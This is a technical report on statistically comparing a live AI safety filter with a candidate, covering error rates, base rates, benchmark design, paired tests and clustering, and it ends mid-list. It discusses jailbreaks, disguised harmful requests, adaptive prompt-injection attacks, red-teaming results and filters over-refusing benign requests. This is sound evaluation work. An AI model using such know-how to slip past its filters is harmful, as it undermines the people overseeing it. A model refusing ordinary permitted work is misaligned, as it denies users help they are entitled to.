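# Reproducible A/B Measurement of Changes to AI Safety Filters

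## Safety filters and the two errors they make

A safety filter is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that flags harmful inputs to an AI model or harmful outputs from it, so that the service can block or reroute them. Reproducible A/B measurement is a way to decide whether a changed filter is better than the one in service. A team runs both filters on the same fixed set of harmful and benign items, compares their errors item by item, and records enough about the test that others can repeat it.

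Developers often need to compare filters because they keep changing them as attackers find ways around them, customers complain about refusals, and cheaper classifiers become available. The filter is only one of several defences, so comparing two filters doesn't show how safe the whole system is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on the company's Astra model, lists system-level classifiers alongside refusals trained into the model and offline detection of abuse.

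### What a filter reads

The simplest filter reads the user's request before the model answers. An output filter reads the answer, often as the model produces it, and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's first system of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one of each. The two worked separately, so they could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers (testers who try to get past the safeguards) found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The new design cost about 50% more to run.

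A filter's input includes more than what the user types. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so a user can set off a filter with text they didn't write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes a filter that scans user messages, tool calls and the final output of a model that acts through external tools.

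### From a score to a decision

Most filters first give each item a score, which rises with how harmful the item appears, and then flag the item if its score is at or above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold can start by limiting either kind of error. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI started by limiting missed content in the first stage of its biology filter, choosing a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

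An outside tester may never see a filter's score. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail return a verdict without one, according to Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark for such filters. Other filters are language models that reason from a written policy to a label. OpenAI released two of these and acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that they can be slow and expensive to run. For its own internal version, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model will assess.

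Staged filters like this are now common. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores every exchange. The probe is a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and for those exchanges the system adds the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because escalation alone doesn't refuse anyone. A comparison treats the whole cascade as one filter and records its final verdict.

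When a filter flags a request, the service may block it or reroute it to another model. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 handed flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers a far better experience for the user than a refusal (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On Opus 5, the service reroutes flagged cybersecurity requests in the same way but blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Two filters with the same number of false alarms can therefore harm users to quite different degrees.

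### Four outcomes and three rates

Every item is either harmful or benign, and the filter either flags it or passes it.

| | The filter flags it | The filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | True positive (TP): a catch | False negative (FN): a miss |
| **Benign item** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): correctly left alone |

The two errors are the miss and the false alarm. Three rates summarise the table:

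Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the bottom row, so adding more benign items of the same kind to a test changes neither. It does change precision, which uses both rows. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for the second stage of its biology filter, on prompts that it chose for their difficulty. That precision depends partly on how many harmful prompts were in the set, so it is not a good estimate of the filter's precision in service.

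Neither recall nor the false-positive rate means much without the other, because a filter can reach 100% recall by flagging everything or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing. Kang and colleagues report both for the 19 filters they tested, because a filter that flags aggressively will also refuse legitimate requests. They found that filters more often make the opposite error and let harmful items through. On their cybersecurity items, the best recall was 90.2%. OpenAI's text moderation service had a recall of only 0.4%, though it might well look like the better filter if judged on false positives alone. Some of the gap in recall is probably due to the filters being built to different policies.

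Which error is worse depends on what the filter guards against. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company did so because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew the decision would frustrate legitimate users. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models reports that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

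### Why small false-positive rates matter

Harmful requests are rare, which lowers a filter's precision more than people tend to expect. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 benign ones. The service's filter has a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it catches 820 harmful requests, misses 180, and flags 99,990 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 820 / 100,810, or about 0.8%, and it interrupts about 122 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches.

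*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With p for the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful:

Precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The same invented service shows what different improvements would buy:

| Filter (invented figures) | Harmful requests caught per day | Benign requests flagged per day | Precision |
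|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 82%, false-positive rate 1% | 820 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Recall 92%, false-positive rate 1% | 920 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall 82%, false-positive rate 0.5% | 820 | about 50,000 | 1.6% |
| Recall 82%, false-positive rate 0.05% | 820 | about 5,000 | 14% |

Raising recall by ten percentage points barely changes precision, but it stops another 100 harmful requests a day and may be well worth doing. Changing the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points affects about 10,000 benign requests a day, ten times the number of harmful requests the service receives. A test with 500 benign items cannot measure a change that small, because each false positive changes the measured rate by 0.2 points.

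*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-offending, calculates how low the false-positive rate of any yes-or-no classifier must be for at least half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it must be at least 9,999 times the false-positive rate, so the invented filter, with its 82% recall, would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008% or lower.

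A filter can have low precision and still be acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that if 1 interaction in 1,000 were an attack, a defence that stopped 90% of attacks and let 99.9% of benign interactions through would still be wrong in more than half its interventions. The paper argues that whether this is acceptable depends on how much disruption an intervention causes and what harm it prevents. For example, more false alarms can be justified for a callback before a large bank transfer than for blocking routine calls. The paper also recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, since hardly anyone knows the true one. This is a good reason to judge a changed filter on its recall and false-positive rate, and then calculate precision for any plausible base rate.

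A weakness of the false-positive rate is that it depends on which benign items are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined classifiers that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One classifier ranked attacks above non-attacks quite well (0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 0.076. With the same classifier, threshold and share of attacks, precision rose to 0.117 when all the non-attacks were plainly benign and fell to 0.039 when they were all hard negatives, which are cases that a detector easily mistakes for attacks.

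Flag rates reported for Fable 5 since its release also vary widely. Anthropic said at launch that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, two firms that test AI models found higher rates. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures include both correct and incorrect flags, and a session is a different unit from a task. Even so, a flag rate for Fable 5 is meaningful only with a description of the requests behind it.

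### Is the new filter better?

In this report, the live filter is the one now in use, and the candidate is the changed version that may replace it. The questions are whether the candidate is better, by how much, and whether someone else would get the same result. Public announcements of filter changes rarely answer all three questions.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing. Either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one could produce that drop. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology, which is somewhat reassuring but does not measure recall. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and explained that the drop came partly from a decision to let the model look for software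 vulnerabilities, which means that some of the improvement came from changing what counted as harmful.

The measured size of an improvement can also depend heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one. The underlying paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the same two figures as shares of all production traffic, though the two measures nearly coincide because harmful requests are so rare. But the paper's table of systems lists the last-generation filters at 0.073%, and the fall from there to 0.05% is only about a third. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 report and the 0.073% figure from the comparison in the later paper, and both may be accurate.

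An A/B comparison on fixed items is meant to remove this sort of ambiguity, though the name may mislead readers who know it from web experiments. In a web experiment, a company splits its users at random into two groups, shows each group a different version of a page and compares the averages. It needs two groups because a visitor can see a page for the first time only once. Filters are easier to test because scoring a stored conversation doesn't change it. A (the live filter) and B (the candidate) can therefore both judge every item, so neither gets an easier set. Random groups of users are still useful for measuring effects that appear only when people respond to a filter's decisions.

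Cunningham and colleagues made roughly both kinds of comparison. Their red-teaming resembled the two-group kind, but without random assignment. The older filters and the exchange classifier faced different numbers of attacks and guarded different models, though they believe the difference in models mattered little. In a later experiment, they ran the competing classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, so when two classifiers disagree, someone can read the text they disagree about.

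## What must be held fixed: the benchmark and the live baseline

To compare two filters item by item, a team needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled items, and a live filter that stays the same throughout the test. Both are hard to keep fixed. Teams regenerate attacks, reinterpret labels, and compare the candidate filter with results recorded months earlier, when the live filter was used with a different model. Any of these can change the result by more than a real improvement would.

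### What goes into the benchmark

The harmful side of a benchmark should include adversarial items, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a filter. The benign side needs both ordinary requests and requests that look harmful but aren't, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

The team should save the adversarial items and reuse them. Automated attack software writes different prompts for each system, often with unequal computing budgets, and small changes in its settings can greatly change how often it succeeds. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, therefore run the attacks once, keep the prompts that work, and give every system the same ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also recommends archiving attack prompts, as a "stable basis of comparison". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires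 valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates (the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer) that nobody can meaningfully compare.

How a team chooses the attacks also affects the comparison. If it fills the harmful side of the set with 200 attacks that got past the live filter, the live filter's recall on them is 0% by construction. A candidate that is different but no better overall will catch some of them and look like a large improvement. Such attacks are worth keeping, but the set needs others too, and the team should report the two groups separately.

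Choosing only the most successful attacks creates a different problem, because an attack that both filters miss doesn't help in choosing between them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, a set made up of the prompts that beat the most models succeeded 81.8% of the time on average and clearly separated 71.1% of the pairs of models tested. A set spread more evenly over the harmful goals succeeded less often, at 73.3%, but separated 84.4% of the pairs.

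Sets made up only of harmful items are common, as Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) warns, but they cannot show an improvement, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. Real filters show the same problem less obviously. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran three filters on 100 harmful requests, 100 benign look-alikes and 100 ordinary benign requests, all in text:

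| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Benign look-alikes flagged | Ordinary benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

WildGuard flags more of the harmful requests than Llama Guard 3, by 19 points. It also has a wider gap between the shares of harmful and ordinary benign requests it flags (87 points against 80). But when the benign requests are look-alikes, Llama Guard 3 has a much wider gap (71 points against 22). The team should report the rates for the two benign groups separately, because the ordinary requests show how often the filter would interrupt typical users, while the look-alikes show whether it can tell a harmful request from one that merely resembles it.

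The benign items should also come from more than one source. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 filters on 79,331 items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, but all the benign items came from a single collection, which they acknowledge could bias the results. The ranking of the filters did hold when they analysed that collection separately. Kang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by writing a benign item on the same topic as each harmful one, so a filter can't use the topic to tell them apart.

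### Labels and the written policy

A harmful label means that some policy forbids the item, and the benchmark should identify that policy. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and wrote each harmful item to break a particular rule, so anyone who disputes a label can look up the rule.

Without a written rule, the measured recall depends on choices that few readers will notice. Most of the items Harsh and colleagues used came with a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they labelled an item harmful if its score was above 0.5. At that cut-off, the filter Qwen Guard had a recall of 84.0%. With exactly the same verdicts from the filter, its recall would have been 71.2% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 92.3% at 0.7.

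Qwen Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted it as a flag, which ranked the filter first of the 14. Counting it as a pass would have cut recall to 46.8% and ranked it tenth. Either choice is defensible, but a team that used one for the live filter and the other for the candidate could report a 37-point gain in recall that came only from the change in scoring.

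Some labels will be wrong whatever the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which presents a benchmark for image filters, reports that annotators judged 95% of its labels reasonable after checking whether the stated policy supported each one. Merging older datasets adds work because each defines harm differently. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined 32,460 items from nine sources by relabelling them under one scheme of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the difficult cases.

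A comparison can tolerate a fair number of bad labels. If both filters give the same verdict on a mislabelled item, the error affects both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Label errors change the result only where the filters disagree, so those are the labels to check, ideally by someone who doesn't know which filter flagged which item.

*CourtGuard* (2026) shows how checking labels can bias a benchmark towards a classifier. Its auditors reviewed cases in which the CourtGuard classifier had flagged an item despite its label, and changed the label only if all three people agreed with the classifier's reasoning. The resulting flip rates were 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two widely used datasets. Many of these corrections may be right, but they all favour the classifier that prompted them. A team that used its candidate filter to clean its benchmark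 this way would bias the comparison towards the candidate.

When the policy changes, the team has to relabel the whole benchmark and rescore both filters under the new rules. Anthropic's policy changed, for example, when it began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

### Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark, *Safety-Flag* (2026), puts most of this into practice. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign, and converted their labels to either "flag" or "don't flag". Six general-purpose language models, four dedicated filters and three reference models then classified the same items. Hu released the list of items and every model's result on each, so a team with a new filter can compare it with the other systems without running them again.

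The main finding is that accuracy does not show which way a model errs. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama's accuracy was 54% and OLMo's was 68%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick OLMo despite the harmful items it missed. These tendencies hardly varied between repeated runs and persisted when any one of the seven benchmarks was removed.

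The dedicated filters flagged between 4% and 19% of benign items, while the general-purpose models flagged 33% on average. But among the dedicated filters, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so part of its poor recall comes from testing it against rules it wasn't built to enforce.

Hu also had two language models relabel 150 items without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For items from one source, Aegis, it fell to 0.68 and 0.61, while the two models still agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests that the lower agreement comes from errors in the Aegis labels, though only 25 of the items were from Aegis and the two models may share a bias.

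Safety-Flag can separate models that differ by tens of points, but its benign set of about 700 items is far too small to detect the differences of a fraction of a point that matter for a mature filter.

### Freezing the live filter

The live filter consists of a classifier and its settings. Before the test starts, the team should record the classifier's version, threshold, prompt template and input preprocessing, as well as the model it guards.

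The version matters because newer releases can be worse on some kinds of content. Kang and colleagues tested several generations of Meta's Llama Guard. On items based on the GDPR, the European privacy law, recall fell from 60.2% with version 2 to 24.5% with the larger model of version 3 and 3.4% with version 4. On items about messaging platforms, it rose over the same versions from 36.3% to 49.4% and then 54.8%. Any comparison with Llama Guard should therefore name the version. The threshold also has to be the one in service, because a classifier's error rates change with its threshold.

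When the filter is a language model, the prompt template is the fixed text around each item. Hu tested the template's effect by swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag". On a set of moral judgements, the swap raised the share of benign items that OLMo-2-7B flagged from 3% to 73% and lowered the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%. Rewording the instruction usually didn't change whether a model flagged too much or too little, but it could change by how much. One rewording cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on a set of benign look-alikes from 97% to 49%. If the candidate comes with a new template, the template is part of the candidate, and the live filter keeps its old one.

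Preprocessing is anything done to an item before it reaches the filter, such as shortening long text or dropping images. It needs the same care as the template, because the filter can't classify content that preprocessing has removed.

The model behind the filter may word its answers differently each time, so if the filters being compared read answers, the team should store one set and give it to both. How much harm a flag prevents also depends on the model. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard flagged all 100 harmful requests sent to each of two models. That cut the attack success rate from 45% to zero for Pixtral-12B, but only from 5% to zero for InternVL3-8B, which refused most of the requests even without the filter.

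Old results for the live filter are a poor substitute for running it again. Zhang and colleagues found that results from the same test could drift by up to 10 points between collection periods. Running both filters in the same period removes most of that problem.

The baseline must also be the filter that users currently have. Red Hat compared a filter made of hand-written text patterns with a small trained classifier. The patterns caught 16.5% of harmful prompts, while the classifier caught 82.3% with slightly fewer false positives. This gain is real but irrelevant to a team whose live filter is already a good classifier. A hypothetical new filter with 60% recall would beat six of the 14 filters tested by Harsh and colleagues and lose to the other eight, so its developers could report either result by choosing the baseline. Using an out-of-date version of the team's own filter as the baseline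 is a subtler form of the same problem, and probably a more common one.

### Counting the filter's flags apart from the system's refusals

A harmful request can fail because the filter blocks it or because the model behind the filter refuses to answer. Published results often attribute both to the filter. Zhang and colleagues separated them for WildGuard, using the same two models and 100 harmful requests in each condition. Anyone who runs the system can easily do this, because a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted the fixed messages exactly and used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers.

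Share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

| What the filter read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

All three rows used the same filter, and an ordinary results table would describe them identically. In the first row the filter reads only text, so the request never reached it. It also flagged none of 200 benign image inputs, which means it wasn't judging images at all. The system could still look safe because the model itself refused requests. With a similar text-only filter in front of InternVL3-8B, the system refused 91 of 100 requests, and all 91 refusals came from the model. With a filter that could read images, it refused all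 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the filter.

The 99% figure describes something no deployed filter could do, because the attacker sends only the disguised request. A filter that could recover the plain request from it would already have defeated the attack. WildGuard appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 points when given the plain request, but cut it by only 9 to 20 points when given the disguised one. The smallest of the four reductions on disguised requests was not statistically significant.

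The study's most dramatic result is for a different defence, ECSO, in which the model checks its own answer and, if it finds harm, writes a new one using a caption of the attached image. On one model, ECSO's measured benefit was 63 points when it read the plain request and 3 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it read only what the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues took these two measurements on different days. When they collected both together, the smaller benefit was 11 points, still not significant. The fall from 63 to 3 is therefore imprecise, but a large gap remained in all four cases they repeated.

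Where the gap was large, it came mostly from the final step, although they had preregistered a prediction that it would come from ECSO's harm check. The final step wrote its new answer to the plain request, so the model was refusing an undisguised harmful question and the test no longer measured the attack.

This mistake is easy to make in code. A benchmark often stores the plain request next to the text the attacker sent, and a program can pass the wrong one to the filter. Zhang and colleagues found this hazard in other published test code, but they found no published results that it had inflated. The safest remedy is to label the two fields clearly and let the filter read only the text the attacker sent.

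For a comparison of filters, the arithmetic leads to a simple rule. The system's refusals are the sum of the filter's flags and the model's refusals of whatever the filter passed, so either part can change while the other hides it. An invented test on 100 harmful items shows both ways of going wrong:

| Invented test | Filter flags | Model refuses of the rest | System refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live filter, current model | 60 | 25 | 85 |
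| Candidate, current model | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Live filter, new model | 60 | 35 | 95 |

The candidate's recall is ten points higher, but it caught only requests the model would have refused anyway, so the system is no safer on these items. The new model improves the system by ten points with no change to the filter. A team should therefore count the filter's flags separately from the system's refusals, on both benign and harmful items. Running the same items with no filter shows which flags changed the outcome.

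### Attackers adapt while the benchmark stands still

The main objection to a fixed benchmark is that real attackers study whatever filter is in service and change their methods until something works, while the attacks in the benchmark stay the same. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over the defences tested on one model, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and that the rate reached as much as 50% against some of the defences that had looked strongest.

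This is correct as a warning against treating recall on a benchmark as a measure of safety, since a filter that catches 95% of stored attacks may catch far fewer next month. But an A/B test has the narrower purpose of finding which of two filters does better on the same items, and a fixed set has a clear advantage for that. If testers attack each filter afresh, the result depends on their skill, luck and the hours they spent on each, and it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the filters.

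Comparisons between conditions can also be more stable than the absolute rates. When Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge the same stored answers, the attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four between judges, but the same condition was safer under all four.

But if adaptive attacks hurt some defences much more than others, the ranking on a fixed set may not hold under adaptive attack. A candidate filter that has learned to recognise the stored attacks could beat the baseline on the benchmark but do worse in service. The best solution is to run adaptive attacks first and then a fixed test. Testers spend equal effort attacking each filter, and the team saves every attack they find and runs both filters on the combined collection. Each filter will score badly on the attacks written against it, so the useful comparison is how each one performs on the attacks written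 against the other.

### Renewing the benchmark

Benchmarks become less useful over time. Filters improve until they all catch the same items, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Benchmark items also leak into training data. Hu notes that two of the dedicated filters, WildGuard and Aegis, had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, and reports those results separately. A team that reuses a benchmark can also tune its filters to it without meaning to. Meanwhile, users ask about new topics and attackers adopt new methods that a fixed benchmark doesn't cover.

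With the method in *Jailbreak Distillation*, a team can produce a fresh set of items with little human work by rerunning the attack software with newer models and attacks. But the fresh set may be much easier or harder than the old one. Prompts selected at random from one pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, while a selection of the most successful prompts from the same pool succeeded 81.8% of the time. A team that changed its selection rule between versions could therefore see attack success move by almost 30 points even if no system had changed.

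Versions therefore need to overlap. The simplest way is to run both filters on the old set and the new one for at least one round. In an invented example, recall comes out as follows:

| Recall (invented figures) | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Live filter | 82% | 71% |
| Candidate | 84% | 78% |

The candidate has higher recall than the live filter on both sets, by two points on the old and seven on the new. But the new set is harder, so a team that compared the live filter's score on the old set with the candidate's score on the new one would wrongly conclude that recall had dropped by four points.

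After that round, the team can keep part of the old set in every later version to make results comparable. Old attacks are also worth keeping because attackers can return to them as soon as a new filter stops catching them. The team should decide which items to retire before it sees the candidate's results, since it could otherwise drop the ones the candidate gets wrong.

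## Comparing two filters item by item

With the benchmark and the live filter fixed, the team runs both filters on every item and records the two verdicts side by side. A harmful item has four possible results: both filters flag it, only the candidate does, only the live filter does, or neither does. Only the items on which the verdicts differ, called discordant items, affect which filter has the higher recall, because an item that both filters catch or both miss counts equally for each.

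### The paired table

The following invented test has 1,000 harmful items:

| Invented test | Live filter flags | Live filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate flags** | 780 | 70 (b) | 850 |
| **Candidate passes** | 40 (c) | 110 | 150 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 (n) |

The live filter's recall is 82% and the candidate's is 85%. The gain depends only on the two discordant cells and the number of items:

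Gain in recall = (b − c) / n = (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

Most published comparisons would give only the 82% and the 85%, which are consistent with many different item-by-item results. The candidate might catch everything the live filter catches plus 30 more items, or it might miss 123 items that the live filter catches and catch 153 that the live filter misses. The benign items need a separate table, in which a flag counts as an error.

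### How precise the gain is

The standard error estimates how much the measured gain would vary if the team drew another 1,000 items of the same kind. For paired verdicts it is:

Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example, the standard error is √109.1 / 1,000, or about 1.04 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, so it runs from about 1 to 5 points.

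Suppose the team had kept only the two totals and analysed them as results from two separate sets of 1,000 items. The standard error would then be:

Unpaired standard error = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000)

Without pairing, the standard error is about 1.66 points, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. The team would then conclude from the same verdicts that the candidate might be no better. To match the precision of the paired comparison using separate sets of items, the team would need about 2,500 harmful items for each filter.

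The formulas are decades old, but people who test language models long ignored them and declared the model with the highest score the winner. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply them to language models, and much of the later work builds on it. Its method averages the differences between two models' scores on each question, so it also works for scores other than right or wrong.

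The interval is based on the assumption that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. It therefore accounts for chance variation in which items of this kind entered the benchmark, but not for changes in attackers' methods.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether the discordant items split too unevenly for chance to be a good explanation. If the two filters had the same true recall, each discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed split and every more uneven one. With m discordant items, of which k fall in the smaller cell:

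p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For a split of 70 to 40, p is about 0.005. The approximate test is easier to do by hand:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √110 = 2.86

This gives a p-value of about 0.004, compared with about 0.07 for the unpaired analysis. If the filters were equally good on items of this kind, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about four of every 1,000 tests. The probability that the candidate is no better isn't necessarily 0.4%, because it also depends on how plausible a gain was before the test.

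The versions of the test can disagree when there are few discordant items. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with a split of 16 to 6. The approximate test gives p = 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p, gives 0.035.

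Fagerland and colleagues then calculated how often each version would wrongly report a difference in 9,595 scenarios where none existed. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test did so only 2% of the time on average, so it is too cautious and misses real differences. The approximate test's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact test and a common variant of the approximate test that includes a "continuity correction".

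Current software often does what they advise against. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, has a McNemar function that uses the exact test below 25 discordant items and the continuity correction above that. The choice of version matters little in practice, because if it would change the decision, the evidence is weak anyway. A team should still choose its version before running the test.

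A p-value does not measure the size of the gain. A split of 70 to 40 gives the same p whether the benchmark has 1,000 harmful items or 100,000, but the gain is 3 points in the first case and only 0.03 points in the second. The team should report the gain and its confidence interval as well as p.

### When pairing helps

Pairing helps when the two filters find the same items hard. In Miller's terms, the variance of the paired difference (the square of its standard error) is the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance of the two sets of scores. These three invented candidates all raise recall from 82% to 85% on the same 1,000 items:

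| Invented candidate | Only the candidate flags | Only the live filter flags | Standard error (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live filter with a lower threshold | 30 | 0 | 0.54 | below 0.0001 |
| A retrained version of the live filter | 70 | 40 | 1.04 | 0.004 |
| A new filter with unrelated misses | 153 | 123 | 1.66 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the standard error is the same as in the unpaired analysis, so pairing didn't improve precision. The first row gives the strongest evidence of higher recall, but a lower threshold also flags more benign items, so it doesn't make the filter better.

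Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, and calls the precision gained from pairing "free". *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general, because it only requires a better analysis of existing results. For safety filters, though, the benefit varies widely.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on 5,924 prompts, a mix of benign prompts and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Two of the filters, LightGBM and a support vector machine, judge a prompt mainly by the words it contains. One was right and the other wrong on only 148 prompts. LightGBM was right on 94 of these and the support vector machine on 54, so the test could detect a gap of just 0.7 percentage points in accuracy (p = 0.0013).

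*Semalith v1.4* (2026), a developer's report on a small safety classifier, shows the opposite case. On 2,000 items from the WildJailbreak benchmark, version 1.3 of the classifier got 1,873 right and Meta's PromptGuard 2 got 1,833, a difference with p = 0.019. The report's test statistic implies about 276 discordant items, meaning items that only one filter got right. Two filters with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have about 273, so pairing the results added almost no precision.

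All of this requires each filter's verdict on each item. The Semalith report is mainly about version 1.4, but its significance tests are for version 1.3 because the developer hadn't yet generated item-by-item verdicts for the newer version. Chandrahas had the same problem when he reanalysed nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so he had to use an unpaired test, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. He expects that a paired test would find fewer such cases.

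The evalci library takes a table with one row for each item and model. A team comparing filters can store its verdicts in the same way, with extra columns for the label and for the original version of each disguised request. For three or more filters, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a joint analysis that gives the same result as the paired test when there are only two filters.

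### Many variants of one attack

The calculations so far treat every item as a separate piece of evidence, but adversarial items are often related because a team can turn one harmful request into dozens of prompts by encoding, translating or rewording it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of 33 safety filters, includes 6,406 jailbreak items made from 720 base requests, about nine versions of each. A filter that recognises a request in one version is more likely to recognise it in another, so nine versions of one request provide less evidence than nine unrelated requests.

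Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. A cluster is a set of related items, such as all the versions of one request. Each item's difference is +1 if only the candidate flags it, −1 if only the live filter does, and 0 otherwise. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average gain from each item's difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster and square each cluster's total.
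3. Add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of items.

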